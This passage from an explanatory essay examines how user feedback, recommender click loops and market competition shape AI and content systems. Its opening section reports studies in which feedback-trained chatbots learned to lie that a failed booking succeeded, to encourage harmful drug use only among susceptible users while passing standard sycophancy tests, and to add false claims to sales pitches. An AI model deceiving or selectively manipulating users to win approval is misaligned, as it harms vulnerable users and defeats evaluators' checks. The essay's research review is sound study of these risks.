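A model trained on user feedback can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with users simulated by other language models, partly because an experiment on real people would raise ethical problems. They had a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to these users, trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback, and repeated the cycle several times.

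In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.

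Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible and included clues to each user's character in the conversation. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users but still gave the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

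An A/B test would probably miss this behavior too. Since 98% of users get the same advice as before and the other 2% are happier with theirs, average satisfaction would rise slightly. The feedback had changed only the cases in which the model gave good advice. The model still had the ability, since it gave good advice to most people.

The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training data, but this didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the problem. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and began to talk users out of traveling instead.

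The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users susceptible, so the experiment can't show how common such people are among users of real products or how often they click thumbs-up. It does show that a minority as small as 2% can be enough to teach a model this behavior. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

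### Feedback after the outcome

People might give better feedback if they knew how the advice had turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train models on such feedback without waiting for real consequences or exposing anyone to harm. After a conversation, an AI model simulates what the user would do next and what would happen. A person or another AI model then sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

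A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, a shopper who is 90% sure of the claim expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and rates the chatbot highly. A simulation based on the television's real features gives −1. If the simulation lacks data on the resolution and assigns a 50% chance that it is 8K, it gives an average of 0 whatever the chatbot claimed, so the false claim no longer makes the television look better. This works only if the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims for its facts.

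Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot to give shopping advice, using ratings from a larger AI model. One version learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and then rated the chatbot again.

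| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome (1 to 5) | Actual value to shopper (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots would have scored about the same in an A/B test based on the first rating. But people who used the one trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, which counts as 0.

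Training on immediate feedback made the chatbot much worse at advising shoppers but hardly reduced its accuracy elsewhere. Across four tests of whether a model invents facts, the original model's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

The shopping task is unusually easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need to change for decisions with many stages and long-term effects. Even in the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would not have found out.

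Simulation could help with the bakery question, where ordinary hindsight fails because the owner sees the profits from only one plan. A simulator could run both plans through the same 1,000 days of demand. The percentile answer's advantage of $12 a day would then be clear, with a standard error of only about $1, and a judge could reward the answer without understanding percentiles. But the simulator has to model demand accurately. If it assumes the shop sells exactly 100 loaves every day, the plain answer will again look better.

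## What recommender systems show about selection by clicks

Companies such as Google and TikTok use people's behavior to select videos on a larger scale than any A/B test of a chatbot. Their recommender systems predict how likely a person is to respond to each item, for instance by finishing a video or replying to a post. The systems combine these predictions into a score and show the items that score highest. They then use people's responses to improve the next predictions, but they only get responses to items they have shown.

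Suppose a platform has room for one video and picks the one that viewers are most likely to finish. It has plenty of data on a familiar kind of video, which viewers finish 30% of the time. They would finish an unfamiliar one 40% of the time, but only two of its first ten viewers did, so the platform's estimate is 20%. (A video with a 40% finish rate has about a 17% chance of being finished by two or fewer of its first ten viewers.) The platform shows the familiar video to the next million people, and the estimate for the unfamiliar one stays at 20% because nobody sees it. If ten more people saw it, about four would finish it, which would raise the estimate to 6 out of 20, or 30%, the same as the familiar video's.

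If the platform overestimates a video's appeal, it shows the video, people skip it, and the estimate falls. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found signs of such underestimates on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. This was a tiny change, since an average user gets about 400 videos a day. But late-night use in this group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended.

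Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and similar entertainment, and that responses to the sleep videos corrected this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the platform recommended more videos about games and anime to the boosted group, and fewer about books. But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games, so it isn't clear what the system learned. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the boosted group saw a sleep video, against 2% of the control group. If the videos caused the whole difference, they must have nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw one because of the boost.

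Whatever the system learned worked against the campaign, which aimed to get people to sleep. Showing them something new gave the platform better information about what keeps them watching at 3 a.m.

### Early choices and later ones

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a platform that keeps retraining on responses to its own recommendations. The researchers gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes, added ten new items in each round and compared six recommenders. One recommended at random, and an ideal one had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item. The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the result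 is 5/15, or about 0.33.

When the researchers trained each recommender only once, similar users' choices briefly became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations. When they retrained the recommenders in every round, choices kept growing more alike under all of them except the random one, without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value also tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to a similar user's.

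On average, these simulated users could see 98% of an item's value before choosing it. But like real people, they favored items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it. A feedback loop can therefore narrow what people choose even when there is almost no recognition gap. The simulation doesn't show how strong this effect is on real platforms. The narrowing may also be avoidable, because in a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence made choices more varied and more valuable.

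Real people also respond to what others have chosen. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

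Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing the counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version, the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of at random, and success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

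More votes correct random mistakes only if people judge independently. But in the music experiment, a few lucky early downloads could influence everyone who came later. Such luck can hurt an ordinary song as easily as a strange one. The experiment also measured a song's quality by its popularity with independent listeners, so it couldn't detect a song that was better than most listeners realized.

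The follow-up *Leading the Herd Astray* showed 12,207 participants counts that reversed the songs' popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal wasn't self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

### Clicks that misstate what people want

People sometimes click on things they don't value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl might refill it, although the guests may want the chips put somewhere else.

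In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. On average,

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

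Here v is the average value of an item, and W is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time. q is the probability that the considered side still wants more after an item, and p is the probability that the item makes the impulsive side want more. The first part of each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items they keep watching after they have had enough, losing W on each. The user stays away if the total value would be negative.

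Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually moves to content that hooks people more.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length sees steady progress until the user abruptly quits. But sessions can also get longer because the content is better. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, a session also lasts 14 items, but its value to the user is 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether the content has improved.

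Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for them. If v = 1.5 + p, for example, the value of a visit to the user rises from 5 to about 9.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.68, then falls. A platform that maximized session length would push p to almost 0.935, where a visit has almost no value to the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content only because it hooks people more, or because it holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. Bing's bug, which made people search more, had a similar effect. The researchers also prove that maximizing engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible if no content hooks people much and all of it is about equally valuable.

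A platform can use surveys to check whether engagement is a good guide. If people's happiness rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. Surveys work in this model because the considered side knows what a visit is worth on average. They would help less with the bakery question, since an owner who doesn't understand the percentile answer will also rate it low in a survey.

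A platform can sometimes add information that its users lack. Job seekers, for example, may not know which employers are likely to hire them. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes field experiments with recommendations that combine job seekers' preferences with their chances of being hired, on the theory that ranking by either alone serves job seekers badly.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

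In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. At the time of the study, February 2023, the site's algorithm chose tweets by predicted engagement. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in a mixed order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

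Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But Milli and colleagues found that users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated above a chronological one about 52% of the time, and a political tweet about 45% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies.

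This is good evidence that engagement was a poor guide to users' stated wishes, at least for politics, but weaker evidence that stated wishes are a better standard. When the researchers ranked the same tweets, about 20 per user, by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. With a larger pool of tweets, the ranking might have included civil ones by opponents that users were happy to read.

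YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. These users may spend so much time on social media because the algorithm suits them, or they may have got used to it. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says satisfaction also drops sharply on a chronological feed. Mosseri has a stake in this, because Australia is considering whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed.

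Two field experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether platforms must give up engagement to improve what people see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski hid toxic content from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The users spent less time on these sites and more on others. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which can lead them to click whether or not they are glad to have seen it.

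*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on three platforms for six months during the 2024 US presidential election. Four of the five aimed to reduce political polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge summarized the result in the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. At least one of the rankings replaced political posts with other posts instead of only hiding them, which may be why engagement held up. If so, some content that platforms rarely show can hold people's attention about as well as the content it replaces.

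### Showing uncertain items on purpose

Platforms can weaken the feedback loop through exploration, which means showing some items because their value is uncertain. One common method, Thompson sampling, gives each item a random score drawn from the range of values consistent with the data. With only ten viewers, the unfamiliar video's estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a draw from a bell curve would exceed 30%, and the video would be shown again, about 21% of the time. If 100 people had seen it and the estimate was still 20%, it would be shown again less than 1% of the time.

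An ordinary A/B test undervalues exploration, the practice of recommending items whose appeal is uncertain. Users in the test group often enjoy these items less at first. When they discover a good video, the platform can recommend it to everyone, including the control group, so the comparison misses much of the benefit.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users into a test group and a control group. They worked on a short-video platform that serves billions of people. In the test group, the platform reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and a video lost this help once it had received a set number of positive responses. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the test group than in the control group went on to receive at least 10,000 further positive responses. The increase was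 about the same for videos that received 10 million.

The ordinary ranking had therefore been hiding many videos that people would have liked, including some potential hits. This is the best evidence that the loop in the first example matters in practice. Most users had never seen these videos, so they hadn't misjudged them.

Su and colleagues then tested for an effect on satisfaction, which they predicted from survey data. When they removed a random part of the videos for four weeks, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. In a separate six-week test, they ranked videos with a form of Thompson sampling, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. People also responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Removing videos may hurt more than adding them helps, though, and Su and colleagues say the benefit of a larger collection may level off.

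Boosting little-explored content often backfires, according to *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a report on the feed of Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. Taobao's engineers instead collected items that the system had scored highly but never shown. With these added to the feed, users discovered 3.47% more categories and finished 2.62% more videos. Adding random unexplored items gave no significant benefit. But the engineers' method wouldn't help the unfamiliar video in the first example, because the system gives that video a low score.

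*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a recommender that used a language model to explore new interests improved both novelty and satisfaction. The evidence of satisfaction was that people played and finished more of the recommended content, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people would also do this with content that hooks them without satisfying them.

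Exploration corrects a lack of exposure, which is different from a recognition gap. If a chatbot gave the percentile answer to 1,000 more bakery owners and most of them pressed thumbs-down, the company would only become more certain that owners dislike it. Exploration would help if owners came to appreciate the answer after seeing it several times, as in a primacy effect.

### From videos to answers

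Preference training has a similar loop, because a model gets scores only for answers it gives. Suppose a model gives the percentile answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the training program scores eight attempts at each question. The answer then turns up for fewer than 1 question in 100. On the other questions, training can't reinforce it, even if the reward model strongly favors it. Mode collapse makes this worse, since the model then gives fewer unusual answers. Developers can explore too, by sampling more answers or prompting the model for different kinds.

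An answer that a model has stopped giving can be much harder to restore than a video that a platform has stopped recommending. The platform still has the file and can put it back into people's feeds at once. But training changes the weights that produce a model's answers, so getting an answer back might take a new prompt, more training or an old copy of the weights. A recommender can also keep showing inventory lectures to the few people who enjoy them, while a chatbot gives most people roughly the same default answers.

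Over a longer period, though, recommenders also affect what people produce. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Two of the experiments support this. In Su and colleagues' test, creators in the group with exploration made more videos that found an audience than creators in the control group. In Stalinski's, people who saw less toxic content also posted less of it. If a creator gives up because nobody sees their work, a better ranking can later show people the existing videos, but it can't recover the ones the creator would have gone on to make.

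## How market adoption chooses between models

An AI company may stop developing a kind of model that customers won't pay for, just as a video creator who never finds an audience may stop making videos. Whether the better models survive depends partly on what customers can tell about a product and when they can tell it.

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge once they have used them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

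AI services have features of search, experience and credence goods. A customer can compare prices before subscribing. Someone who asks for a script to rename 500 files finds out at once whether it works, so the script is an experience good, though a security hole in it may stay hidden. After a tutoring session, a student knows whether the explanation was clear, but not whether another tutor would have taught them more. A legal opinion is mostly a credence good, because a badly drafted clause may do no harm until there is a dispute. But a lawyer could check the opinion, so it can be a credence good for one buyer and not for another.

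### Competing on what customers can see

Markets for credence goods can fail even when everybody understands the situation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard model in which a customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which, but an expert can tell. The expert's expensive treatment costs 6 to provide and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one 0. A customer who walks away gets 1.6.

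If no rule binds the experts, they earn most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher of their two prices. Customers expect this, so at a price of p a visit is worth

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p

With whole-number prices, customers will pay at most 3. Competition pushes the price down to 3, which leaves 2 for the customer and 1 for the expert. If experts always gave the right treatment, the average customer would get a value of 10 at a cost of 4, leaving 6 to share instead of 3.

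An honest expert can't easily escape this. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, and customers would pay that for a sure solution, but a dishonest expert can also charge 4 and promise honesty. A customer who expects the cheap treatment values the visit at 5 − 4 = 1 and walks away.

AI companies compete on more than price. Suppose that two services sell legal opinions for $20, and that clients can't tell whether a service has checked its citations. Checking costs $2 per opinion. A service that skips it can spend the $2 on faster replies and a clearer layout, which clients do notice, and so win clients from its rival, which must then stop checking too or lose business. Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen, because a company that keeps whatever changes increase sales will drop checks that cost money and don't attract clients.

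Customers can at least push back against faults they notice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a March 2026 update to the GPT-5.3 Instant model improved its accuracy and, in response to user feedback, its tone and conversational flow. Two weeks later OpenAI reduced the model's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Users notice teasers and find them annoying, but few would complain that an answer about a bakery left out percentiles.

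### Reputation, warranties and expert buyers

Reputation gives a service a reason to check its work when clients eventually discover mistakes. Suppose that 10% of unchecked legal opinions contain a serious mistake and that clients discover 1 in 10 of these mistakes. A service that skips a $2 check on each opinion then loses, on average, one client per 100 opinions, so checking pays only if a client's future business is worth more than $200. A warranty that pays $1,000 for each discovered mistake would add $10 to the expected cost of skipping each check, so the service would start checking.

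Erlei writes that liability, which obliges the expert to solve the customer's problem, is the only institution that reliably sustains such markets, though real legal systems enforce it imperfectly. Erlei also cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but giving customers the chance to diagnose their own problem did not.

Expert buyers can protect everyone else if all customers get the same product. A law firm that finds false citations will complain or leave, and other customers benefit when the AI company fixes the problem. But AI companies often give different customers different models. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has used GPT-6 Luna for ordinary chats on the free and low-cost Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol for those on its other paid plans. Complaints from lawyers about Sol won't necessarily improve Luna.

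Erlei had people and language models play the treatment game to see how AI would change credence markets. When language models played both roles without a liability rule, no deals went through, because the AI experts set aggressive prices and the AI customers didn't trust them. When people were the customers, markets with AI experts were generally less efficient than markets with human experts, but the AI experts earned more.

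Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Many chose self-interest, and many others the total gain for both sides. When customers could see the chosen goal, they favored the experts with generous goals, and these markets did better than purely human ones. That advantage disappeared when the goals were hidden.

Disclosure worked partly because customers saw the goals the experts had actually given their models. Customers of a real AI company can't verify what it trained a model to do, and Erlei notes that regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible. The game also lasted only one round, so no expert could build a reputation.

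### Training models to win customers

If customers can't check a seller's claims, a model trained to win customers may learn to make false ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people choosing between them.

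El and Zou trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. They instructed the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new items per task for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
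|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One of the trained model's sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

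The abstract makes the effect look larger than it is by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, figures that come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one extra message in 1,024. The increase for Qwen's social media posts, about 32 extra messages, is too large to be due to chance.

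El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches by the Llama model to people, who preferred the trained version's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. So training on simulated customers made the pitches more attractive to real people. It's less clear that the false claims helped, because the experiment didn't test whether messages with false claims won more often than honest ones, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while their false claims became rarer.

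### Who waits for a better answer

ChatGPT users have often chosen a faster model over a stronger one. Reasoning models do better on hard questions but take longer to answer. Until August 2025, users had to pick one from a menu, and few did. Before GPT-5, less than 1% of users on the free plan and 7% on the $20-a-month Plus plan used a reasoning model each day, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025).

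GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Within days, the share of users using a reasoning model rose to 7% on the free plan and 24% on Plus. Many of them had never picked a reasoning model before, so they can't all have avoided these models out of considered dislike. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that most users don't know there are different models.

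OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users in December 2025. The Decoder, citing WIRED, says the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes another motive, cost, since the fast model is the cheapest to run.

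The trend continued among users who had chosen the reasoning model or paid for a higher plan. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it saw that users preferred faster responses, and in February it shortened it slightly again after testing. In September it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers as well.

Preferring a fast answer can be reasonable. If waiting two minutes raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, and a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, the wait saves only one minute on average, which is less than the wait itself. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, the wait saves half an hour. Most everyday questions are probably more like the first case. People also had other reasons to dislike the router. The Decoder reports that some users found it opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that it steered them toward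 cheaper models.

A company could test whether users reject a slower model because they dislike waiting or because they don't recognize its better answers. It could show them an answer from each model side by side, without labels and after the same delay. If users chose the slow model's answer, they had only disliked waiting. If they chose the fast model's answer even when it was worse, they either hadn't recognized the better answer or preferred the style of the worse one.

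OpenAI has since reduced the wait by letting GPT-6 begin an answer while it is still thinking and add to it later. Free users can still ask ChatGPT to think before it answers. Their preference for speed therefore changed the product's default but didn't remove the ability to reason, although someone who has never heard of reasoning models is unlikely to turn one on.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

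OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman announced GPT-4o's return five days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). All paying users could use the restored model, and VentureBeat reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI (2026) says that some Plus and Pro subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Other users were attached to GPT-4o itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, the trait that led OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 update.

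These users may have been right about quality. Experts also rated GPT-4o's advice on well-being slightly above GPT-5's, and someone who used ChatGPT mainly for personal conversations may have noticed a decline that OpenAI's tests missed. But people also rate flattery highly even when it does them no good, so their loyalty alone doesn't show that GPT-4o was better.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so its share among people who could choose it may have been higher. In its place, OpenAI offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If GPT-4o was better at something that these settings don't reproduce,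 ChatGPT users lost that advantage, although developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API at the time.

### Who stays with a model

Customers' loyalty is easier to study on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. They work for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenRouter earns money when customers want many models, so they have an interest in finding that no single model is enough.

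Most groups of new users soon stopped using the model they had tried, but a few groups stayed much longer. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect. They think these customers had a problem no earlier model could solve, and stopped looking once they found a model that could. Llama 4 Maverick, the model behind the leaderboard dispute, had no such loyal group.

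If this explanation is right, customers can recognize at least some new abilities very quickly. But a company that has built its software around one model may also stay with it because switching is expensive. The records contain no prompts or answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether the model did the job better than its rivals.

Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later. They may have tried the alternatives and found them worse. If so, they chose with more information than users who never left.

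Price explained little of the variation in use. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and the small model Qwen 2 7B about 5 cents, yet Sonnet was used roughly 9,000 times as much. Customers evidently pay for quality they can recognize. The comparison doesn't show how customers would react if one company cut its price, because expensive models also tend to be better.

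Customers on OpenRouter use a variety of models, but most compare them very little. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its OpenRouter data, which runs to April 2026. Many developers of the other applications may have tested several models before settling on one, but someone who sees only one model's answers can't notice that another has become better.

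### When a better model makes its users worse off

Customers may also resist a better model because they have learned to work around the old one's mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which online workers used an AI's recommendations to decide whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but earned nothing if they did.

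The AI was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. A worker who always accepted its advice would break even. A worker who had learned the pattern would accept only the correct 80% of recommendations and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a new AI that made mistakes only on objects the old one had also got wrong, and they earned more than they would have without an update. Others got a new AI that made mistakes on different objects, and they earned less than with the old, less accurate AI.

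The payments explain why. In the worst case, all the new mistakes fall on objects that the worker has learned to trust. The worker still accepts 80% of the recommendations, but now 65% of all objects bring a correct recommendation and 15% a wrong one, so the average is

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

A worker who learned the new pattern perfectly would earn 3.4 cents, only slightly more than before. A customer may therefore have a good reason to reject such an update, especially if another will soon follow. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT four months later.

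Updates can also cause large disruptions in real prediction tasks. Bansal and colleagues trained one simple model on 200 hospital records and another on 5,000 to predict which patients would die. The second was more accurate overall, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Developers can reduce this problem by penalizing new mistakes during training. A moderate penalty made updates much more compatible with little loss of accuracy. A stronger one reduced accuracy more, so protecting users' habits can also hold back improvements.

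### Customers who measure results

Some customers can test a model's answers instead of relying on impressions. A software company can run tests on the code an AI writes and count the faults that reach its users. A laboratory can make a molecule that a model proposes and see whether it works. These customers can reward an answer that looks strange, as long as it works.

A trading desk also has an objective measure, profit, but it is noisy. Suppose an AI-designed strategy earns an average yearly profit equal to the standard deviation of its yearly profits, which would be a good result. Its average profit would be two standard errors above zero only after four years. The desk might drop a good strategy after an unlucky year or keep a bad one after a lucky year.

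Buyers who delegate work seem to have a strong influence on the most capable models. Programming was the largest use by volume on OpenRouter. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol for Codex, its coding product, and for Work, which carries out longer tasks. It added the model to ordinary chats two weeks later, along with automatic visuals and interactive elements. The improved GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for coding and professional work, launched only in Work and Codex. The same day, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan, 25 times the price of the $20 Plus plan.

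Entertainment is a large market too. Roleplay nearly matched programming in volume on OpenRouter, and together with storytelling it made up over half the use of models with downloadable weights. Enjoyment is much of what these users pay for, so they can judge quality fairly well themselves. OpenAI has a reason to value frequent visits even from people who use ChatGPT for free, because it began testing ads on the free and Go plans in February 2026. It says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

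So buyers don't hold all models to one standard. Customers who test code can preserve an unfamiliar but effective technique in a model, and some of that ability may carry over to the same model's ordinary chats. But their tests give a developer no reason to make the model give a bakery owner the percentile answer without being asked.

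## Whether unrewarded abilities disappear or only go unused

An ability can become rarer among the models people use even if no model loses it. Evolutionary biologists separate these two kinds of change with an equation that George Price devised. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, it splits the change in a population's average trait into selection, which occurs because some parents have more offspring than others, and transmission, which occurs because offspring don't perfectly resemble their parents. With AI models in place of parents, and without the transmission term, the Price equation becomes

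change in average ability = Cov(approval, ability) / mean approval

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when models with more of the ability tend to get more approval and negative when they tend to get less.

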